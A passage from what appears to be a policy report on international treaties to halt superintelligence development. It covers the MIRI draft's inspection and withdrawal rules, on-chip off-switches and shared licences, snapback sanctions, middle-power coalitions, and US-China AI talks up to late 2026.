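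Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. That rule would not work in a council of two, because if the United States accused China, nobody would be left to vote. A larger council could solve the problem, but the founders would have to give up some control.

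Letting any Party act alone partly addresses the volunteer's dilemma, because reluctant members cannot block a willing one. It also lets one member start a conflict in the coalition's name. A country with an old quarrel could attack its neighbour's data centre and justify the attack by citing an unauthorised training run, which the draft presumes to be aimed at ASI. Members would have promised not to retaliate against a measured action, but a neighbour outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and might hit back at the other members too. In 2026, Iran damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a war that began with American and Israeli attacks.

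The review after an attack might restrain a small member, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself or an ally. Without a finding, each government would have to decide whether the attack was measured and whether its own promise not to retaliate therefore still applied. The founders would most need that promise when they disagreed, but it would also be least reliable then.

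### If the United States or China withdrew

Under Article XV, a member may leave without anyone else's agreement if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and use that time to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI. It must also move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under control that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, members may still take Protective Actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is working on ASI.

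If the United States gave notice, it would have to ship abroad or destroy its chipmaking equipment and the hardware in all its large AI data centres. Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger implies that one of these, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has computing capacity equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s, which would be worth around $37 billion at the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 each. The United States might be able to veto where its chips went, since the draft does not remove a departing founder from the Council during the notice period.

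A year's notice helps only if the departing country respects it. The United States could instead expel the inspectors and keep everything. Even in the slower 16-bit format, Colossus 2 could then pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and reach 10^26 in two days.

A founder that obeyed Article XV would have no large AI clusters and no advanced chip industry, and could still be attacked. A government that wanted to build ASI would do better to cheat in secret or leave without complying. The article might work for a country that left for some other reason, such as resentment of inspections, but that country could also refuse to hand over its chips.

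Other members would struggle to force either founder to comply. They could refuse to sell the United States chips and chipmaking machines, but it already owns enough chips to do great damage, and many of the countries that would have to enforce the embargo depend on American defence. China makes its own AI chips and could restrict mineral exports in return. Both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues admit that deterring withdrawal is hard in practice. They cite North Korea, a far weaker country, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

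The United States has used similar withdrawal clauses. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, giving six months' notice each time. It blamed the INF withdrawal on Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. Neither treaty required the departing country to disarm first.

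The strongest deterrent to leaving may be that the other founder would resume its own AI development. That would worry a government that feared losing a race. But if the remaining founder believes that ASI would kill everyone, it would be threatening to make that catastrophe more likely. It might still race out of fear that its rival would dominate it, but the departing founder could reasonably doubt that it would.

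The agreement would also have to survive many changes of leadership. If each founder had a 2 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both would remain members after 20 years would be about 45 percent.

### Off-switches, shared licences and chips held abroad

Scher and colleagues leave stronger safeguards out of the treaty text but mention three that worried members could add. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would shut them down permanently. Members could make chips that need regular approval from several governments. Or they could keep important computing hardware in third countries, where someone could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

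| Safeguard | What exists in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual off-switches | Designs for switches inside chips | The owner may find a way round them |
| Licences from several governments | Some of the necessary security features, but no prototype of shared approval | Older chips would not need a licence |
| Computing in third countries | Ordinary commercial data centres | The host may not dare to seize the chips |

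*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block would control circuitry that the chip needs, so an owner would have to defeat a great many of them to unlock one chip.

A shared licence could use the same blocks. The designers would build into each chip the governments' public keys, which verify their digital signatures. Each chip would start with a computing allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Before the allowance ran out, the owner would request a new licence, and the required governments would sign it. If one of them refused, the chip would stop or run very slowly.

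Shared licences would make a founder much easier to punish. A founder can protect itself in the Executive Council by refusing to agree to punishment. With shared licences, the other founder could still disable that founder's chips by refusing to sign, without having to persuade other members to give up trade or risk their pilots.

The allowance would have to be very small, though. With a 30-day licence, Colossus 2 could do about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP before its chips stopped, around 70 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Even a one-day licence would allow more than twice GPT-4's total. Licences that approved individual jobs would be safer, because a chip with permission to run an existing model could not use that permission to train a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this approach as moderately feasible and two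 to five years away. It warns that the people approving the jobs might need to see much of the developer's code.

Shared control is further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a system in which several governments jointly license training, and classed the idea as speculative. The system's designers would still have to decide who holds the keys and what happens if a government does not reply to a request. The paper also cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which such licences need, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so members starting now would wait about five and a half to eight years. They might wait longer under a halt, because a ban on better chips would give owners less reason to replace theirs.

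A founder could still leave once the locks were in place, but probably not suddenly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a country able to make its own chips could gradually produce unlocked ones, which would give others time to react. They are more worried about a country that secretly finds a flaw affecting huge numbers of chips. If security updates needed its signature, it could block the fix and become the only country free of the rules.

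Neither founder would want to expose all its chips at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that countries could take turns, each locking a small share of its chips before the other locks the next. If one stopped, the other would have risked only a little.

Politics is moving away from chips that can be disabled remotely. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that it could remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia replied that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, which it called a gift to hackers. In Washington, the proposed Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported AI chips are. Lawmakers were still considering it in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *The Chip Security Act*, a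 defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill prohibits kill switches. Location checks would help against smugglers but not against a founder that kept its chips at home.

Hosting chips abroad needs no new technology, and Chinese companies already rent large numbers of them in other countries. But those are business arrangements, and no known agreement provides for a host to seize the chips to enforce a halt. The host would face the volunteer's dilemma in its worst form, since it alone would have to confiscate a superpower's property. A founder could also replace the chips it had sent abroad, much as Iran replaced its uranium. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia in December 2015 under the nuclear deal, but after the United States left the deal, Iran rebuilt its stockpile with centrifuges it had kept. To prevent this, members would have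 to move a founder's chip factories as well as its chips.

### Automatic penalties and the sanctions on Iran

A treaty can also make penalties start automatically unless members agree to stop them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this through a procedure called "snapback", which UN Security Council Resolution 2231 put into law. If a participant reported that Iran had seriously broken the deal, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could veto that resolution, but the veto would bring the sanctions back.

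States disputed who had the right to use the procedure. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most Council members replied that the United States no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, triggered it on August 28, 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

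Russia and China refused to accept the result. A day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, they opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it.

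Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia argued Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, leaving no basis for the meeting. France answered that snapback had already restored the older sanctions. Britain accused Russia and China of shielding Iran, and the United States said they wanted to suppress reports about their own dealings with such regimes.

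Snapback therefore protected the decision to restore sanctions from a veto, but not their enforcement. China, which bought most of the oil Iran exported in 2025, considered the sanctions void and could ignore them. A halt treaty could avoid part of this problem by giving its monitors permanent funding and a mandate that needed no renewal.

The MIRI draft could copy the reversed vote. Sanctions on an accused member would begin after a fixed period unless the Executive Council agreed to cancel them, so neither founder could protect itself or an ally with a veto. But either founder could then impose sanctions on anyone by making an accusation and refusing to drop it. The accuser might have to present evidence to independent inspectors first, which would take time.

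Even thirty days would be too long, because on the faster FP8 assumptions a site with 10,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, more than GPT-4's training run used. Members could set a deadline of a day or two, but their customs officers and banks would still have to apply the sanctions. If the offender were the United States or China, many governments would be tempted to find legal reasons not to apply them, as Russia and China did for Iran, unless enough governments had committed in advance to act together.

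## Can a halt hold without the United States or China?

If only one of the United States and China joined a halt, it would probably not last, because the other would keep developing AI and nobody could safely stop it. Together, the two could hold back almost everyone else. Other countries could still disrupt the supply of AI chips if neither joined, and one published agreement relies on this, but its members would be confronting the two governments they most depend on.

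### Four combinations of members

If the United States halted alone, Chinese developers would, on current estimates, reach the American frontier in about three to six months and could then move past it. Washington could still keep AI chips from most of the world. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American export rules reach some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. But China makes its own AI chips, so the United States would need sabotage or force to hold Chinese AI at a fixed level. MIRI warns that members of a halt with their own hardware may quit and rejoin the race if they are not sure they can stop an outside project. The United States would have that doubt about China from the first day.

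If China halted alone, the United States, which leads in AI, would not slow down. China could restrict minerals that American manufacturers need, but the United States would keep its chips, its researchers and its access to TSMC. The main benefit would be political, since a Chinese halt would weaken the argument that America must hurry to stay ahead of China. Without inspections, though, few people in Washington would believe that China had halted. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China is behind in models and hardware and gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. American companies would also still have a reason to hurry because they compete with one another.

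If both the United States and China joined, outsiders would have no large supplier of AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition could attract nearly every other state. MIRI hopes for membership at least as wide as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only five countries are outside that treaty, but four of them have nuclear weapons. If the holdouts from an AI halt also had nuclear weapons, members could not safely bomb them and would have to rely on the embargo and on having inspected or removed the chips those countries already had.

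If both the United States and China refused to join a halt, the remaining countries could not credibly threaten either one with force. They would have to rely on trade pressure, especially over the machines and materials used to make AI chips.

| Measure | Only the United States joins | Only China joins | Both join, others refuse | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip denial | Works on most states, but only slows China | Hardly affects the United States | Works on any state without a large existing stock | Could slow American growth; less effect on China |
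| Sanctions and trade exclusion | Strong against small states; China can retaliate | Mineral controls hurt, but probably not enough | Strong, except against a leader set on ASI | Very costly to members; more promising if early |
| Sabotage | Delays China, with a serious risk of war | Delays the United States, with the same risk | Best prospects, since few holdouts have strong allies | Brief delays and heavy retaliation |
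| Military force | Too dangerous against China | Too dangerous against the United States | Possible against weak states only | Not believable against either |

### Should one country stop first?

PauseAI wants individual countries to pause immediately. It singles out the United States, and California in particular, because nearly all leading AI companies are there, and it cites polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans support a pause. It does not expect any country to give up its competitive advantage for long unless others do the same, so it wants national pauses to be followed by a worldwide treaty.

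Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions in stages as political will grows. The early stages don't require anyone to give up a lead, but they don't slow AI down either. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting lets chips spread and algorithms improve, which makes a later halt harder to verify.

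Both sides of this debate want the same treaty, but they disagree about what a country gains by pausing before there is one. An American pause would show that Washington was serious, but within months it would also use up the lead that gives China a reason to negotiate. A conditional offer seems better than either pausing first or waiting for a treaty. The United States could pass the necessary laws, open some data centres to inspectors and promise to stop on the day China did.

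Another compromise is to slow down without stopping. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would keep scaling up their models but take perhaps a decade to do what might otherwise take a year. Governments would give up less than under a complete halt, but the plan would not do much about holdouts. If members advanced at a quarter of the present speed, a rival nine months behind that kept to the present speed would catch up in 12 months, compared with nine under a complete halt.

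MIRI finds some encouragement in history that the United States and China could work together. Russia and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. In both cases the partners could see the enemy's army, whereas the American and Chinese governments do not agree that ASI is an enemy. The Chinese truce also held poorly. Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, during the war with Japan, and the civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat.

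### An agreement that needs neither superpower

A middle power is a state with significant economic or technical strength, other than the United States or China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that such states have little chance of winning a race to ASI and cannot individually make a superpower stop. They may therefore ally with a superpower and hope for the best, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

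That bet succeeds only if the patron builds ASI first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war on the way, and then respects its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. If each of these had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent.

In late 2025 the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI proposed an alternative, in which middle powers would form a coalition to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building ASI. Members would accept a system for verifying that nobody was developing it. For this, the proposal suggests Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, which cover training limits, chips and research. The proposal's new element is how members would put pressure on non-members.

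Members would first impose comprehensive controls on exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, members would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

The agreement would set its red lines in advance and attach a countermeasure to each. If an outsider crossed one, every member would respond at the same time. The outsider would know what to expect, and any retaliation would fall on the whole coalition instead of on the first country to act.

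The middle-power agreement's automatic joint response improves on the MIRI draft in one respect. Under the MIRI draft, each member decides for itself whether to impose sanctions, so each has a reason to wait for the others. If an American company crossed the red line that triggers a broad embargo, the Netherlands could wait to see what Japan did, whereas under the middle-power agreement both would already have promised to act that day. A government could still break its promise, and the larger the penalty it had to impose, the more it would want to.

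Members would also recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that they could claim self-defence in extreme cases. But their agreement cannot change what the UN Charter permits against countries outside the agreement.

Conjecture and ControlAI expect the tipping effect that Barrett described for environmental treaties, in which outsiders face more pressure to join as the coalition grows. Eventually a superpower might see joining as a way to hurt its rival, which would then face the rest of the world alone.

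### Which countries could bring it into force

The proposal recommends that the agreement take effect when its signatories represent at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Conjecture and ControlAI think a coalition of that size could put meaningful pressure on a superpower, and that middle powers could form one without a superpower's participation. Until the agreement takes effect, governments could sign to show they were willing to take part without provoking Washington or Beijing or paying for sanctions too weak to work.

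The table applies both tests, using International Monetary Fund estimates of 2025 GDP at market exchange rates and United Nations estimates of 2025 population.

| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Japan, UK, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
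| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU and China | 35% | 23% | Yes |

The rich democracies pass the GDP test easily but have about 760 million people, less than half of the 1.65 billion they need. India alone could fill the gap. Without India or a superpower, they would need at least four more large countries, because even Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria together have only about 780 million people, roughly 110 million too few.

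India therefore has a strong bargaining position. It has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, mainly because it objects to the treaty's special treatment of five nuclear powers. A ban on ASI that applied equally to every country would avoid that objection. But India has little control over the chip supply, and it would be giving up future AI to avert a danger its government may not believe in. Nigeria or Pakistan would want to know what they would gain by joining a trade war against two of their most important partners.

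An embargo on the United States would be far more divisive within the EU than joining the American-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica was. France at first opposed joining, and the EU took part only in late June 2026, according to Brookings.

Both tests measure a country's size, which is a poor guide to its power over AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has less than 1 percent of world GDP and about 0.3 percent of world population. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force by themselves, and would control lithography machines and their optics, but not chip production, high-bandwidth memory or most photoresist. A coalition of the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have much more leverage but would fail both tests. A third condition, requiring the main chip suppliers to sign, would keep the agreement from taking effect before it had much power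 over AI.

### What chip suppliers could withhold

In theory, middle powers could greatly harm American AI. Nvidia needs factories in Taiwan to make the chips it designs, and TSMC's newer plant in Arizona still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Brookings lists lithography, optics, measuring equipment, wafers and memory among the products the American technology industry gets from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

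The suppliers depend on the United States as well. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, but their light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If the Netherlands cut off American customers, Washington could try to stop ASML from making machines for anyone. Carrying out an embargo would also be disastrous for TSMC, which earns more than two-thirds of its revenue from North American customers.

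American retaliation would probably take effect faster than the embargo. Cutting off new chips would leave the United States with its huge existing stock, which would do more every year as algorithms improved. But Washington could cut its allies off from American AI almost at once, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Even projects meant to reduce dependence on America are vulnerable to retaliation. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 processors from Nvidia, an American company.

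Brookings expects Washington to respond even to cooperation among middle powers that is much milder than a halt. The United States could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors on national-security grounds, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. The last may be the most effective, because the countries with the most power over chips are among those that would lose the most from a break with the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO.

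The United States may already be trying to prevent rival groupings. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, in which the State Department tells governments that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July with 29 members, but the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a coalition for a halt. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

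Even if applied equally, the embargo would also slow the United States, the leader, more than China, its closest rival. Middle powers already refuse to sell China EUV machines, so that ban would add no new pressure. They could also withhold older machines, spare parts, memory and photoresist, which would hurt, but China has spent years preparing to do without them. The United States has had no comparable reason to prepare. American officials would therefore see the coalition as helping China.

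That imbalance could also affect which superpower joined first. If the EU, Japan, the UK, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India had all signed, adding China would bring the coalition to about half of world GDP, and the United States would be its obvious target. The United States would gain less from joining first, because the same allies already restrict China's access to chips. China could plausibly prefer a halt enforced against the United States to a race it expected to lose, but the United States would then have a strong reason to finish the race quickly.

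Brookings argues that middle powers should never use their position in the chip supply chain to apply pressure, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. In its view, mutual dependence works best when it gives both sides a reason for restraint. This is good advice for a government that wants secure access to AI, but less useful to one that thinks AI will kill its citizens, since restraint on both sides would let development continue.

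### Would the members stick together?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits Conjecture and ControlAI's proposal with an honest account of how much pressure it would take to influence American AI from outside. He thinks this account also shows why it won't happen. He writes that the agreement has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", and he cannot see any American government letting other countries dictate its AI policy.

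If members stopped selling to the United States, Washington could offer South Korea guaranteed access to the best American models and an exemption from chip tariffs in exchange for resuming memory shipments. South Korea would gain a great deal, and the United States would have most of the memory it needed. The coalition would be stronger where one company is the only supplier. If the Netherlands refused to sell EUV machines to the United States, no other member could supply them. But the machines that TSMC and Samsung already own would keep working, so a Dutch embargo would mainly limit future growth.

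Leicht also objects that the campaign itself does harm. He expects governments short of money and anxious about their security to distrust advisers who ask them to use their leverage for a global cause. He also expects Americans to see the campaign as an attempt to regulate their companies without consulting them. He points to the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has been delayed repeatedly, as a sign of how little Europe can do once its rules seriously burden American developers.

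A critic who responded to the proposal online raised a similar worry. Members of the coalition are supposed to share the burden of retaliation, but the United States can put pressure on them one at a time and make leaving early attractive. A co-author called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. The co-author put more weight on leaders' beliefs, arguing that a government would be hard to tempt if its leaders believed that even the best outcome of an American ASI would effectively end their country's independence.

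The reply about conviction is persuasive for a government that already holds that belief, but few do, and the coalition would need many governments to keep holding it through several elections and changes of power. Penalties for defecting might backfire. A state that expected them would be more reluctant to join, and if it later defected, the coalition would be trying to punish a country under American protection. A fund to compensate members that Washington singled out might do more good. If the United States blocked Dutch exports, for instance, the other members could cover part of the loss.

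The same critic pointed out that if American or Chinese leaders thought ASI was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. The proposal acknowledges this and says that even complete isolation might then fail. The author replied that this was why the agreement included a right of self-defence. In the worst case, economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which the author thought had a good chance of working.

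A halt would probably not hold without the United States or China. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan would add theirs if they joined. Those weapons can deter an attack on their owners, but they are much less useful to a country that wants to bomb data centres in the United States or China, which could retaliate on a far larger scale. Sabotage would be more realistic, though it would target the companies that run much of the members' own computing.

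Economic pressure is therefore most likely to work while the superpowers still think ASI is distant or uncertain, but middle powers are unlikely to accept the sacrifice until they think it is close. Signing early, with few obligations until both thresholds are met, partly solves this. Governments could join while little was required of them and would already be organised when opinion changed.

### More limited plans for middle powers

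Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* proposes that middle powers bargain for a share of AI instead of trying to stop it. The plan, published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the view that the United States needs allies to beat China. Under the plan, middle powers would help the United States and insist in return on access to its best AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

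They could make that access harder to withdraw by hosting data centres for American developers, buying shares in those developers and using their models widely. If Washington still refused, Davidson proposes that they threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. The same measure appeared earlier as a way for the founders of a halt to control each other.

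Davidson's plan calls for a halt only near the end, if one country seems close to total dominance. Middle powers would then demand a pause or a slowdown, though Davidson thinks the United States might refuse and regards a pause as temporary. The plan also has middle powers demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse orders to crush other countries. Davidson admits that this would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to show that no combination of people and other AI systems could override the refusal. It would also require the United States to permanently hand military and political power to an AI, which a supporter of a halt would consider a disaster in itself.

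The bargaining plan is much easier to imagine than an embargo, since each government would be pursuing its own interest. It would probably do little to support a halt and could undermine one. New data centres and investors would speed up development. Carrying out the threat to supply China would strengthen the second-largest developer, and Davidson acknowledges that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could bring it sooner. However, a country that hosted data centres and owned shares in the developers would have something to bargain with if it later came to support a halt.

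Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend that middle powers give up on influencing AI development and compete to make good use of frontier AI in their governments and economies. Leicht also recommends defences against misuse, such as AI-assisted crime and terrorism. He thinks that if the next few years go badly enough, countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain might still try to halt AI development, even though it would be "economically suicidal". That is close to the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, except that the countries would be acting in desperation and without a prior agreement on how to respond together.

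### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

Neither the United States nor China signed even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The declaration called for human oversight of AI weapons, clear chains of command and risk assessments. BTW Media counted 35 signatories among the 85 countries present.

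Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Asked which guardrails they had talked about, Trump answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The News International's *Trump’s Beijing summit 2026* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, stressed the "utmost importance" of keeping America's lead in AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* puts that lead at only months, so a government determined to keep it has little room to slow down.

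The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On November 11, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

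The US-China talks on AI are further from a halt than the White House's name for them, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", suggests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole. The Chinese version of the agreement says "AI", and both versions promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Beijing also described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026), a description that would be unlikely if it were preparing to stop.

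The incident channel could still help a halt. If American intelligence found a suspicious training run in a country friendly to China, Washington could ask Beijing about it first. The channel also fits the confidence-building stage that opens the plan by Scher and colleagues. But the next stages would require discussing subjects that some advisers want to leave out. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends limiting the talks to matters such as cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and excluding export controls. That limit may help the talks survive, but negotiations over a halt would have to cover export controls, since they are its main measure against holdouts.

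The United States and China are more willing to restrain others than themselves. Esposito (2026), in *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, finds that the Beijing summit revealed a shared interest in keeping non-state actors from releasing dangerous models, but doubts whether verifiable treaties will follow. Cooperating against criminals and terrorists would give the two governments some practice in sharing intelligence and enforcing rules together, but would not require either to open its data centres to the other's inspectors. The United States has much of what it would need to enforce a halt, including chip export controls and Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories, but it uses these to stay ahead of China.

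Other governments have gone a little further. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text is a modest starting point for a middle-power coalition, because the governments have not yet agreed on a limit and are a long way from agreeing on penalties for exceeding one.

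Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN General Assembly could adopt such a framework over American and Chinese objections, but it would not bind either country. The Security Council could make one binding, but both countries have a veto on the council. A treaty would bind them only if they ratified it, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.
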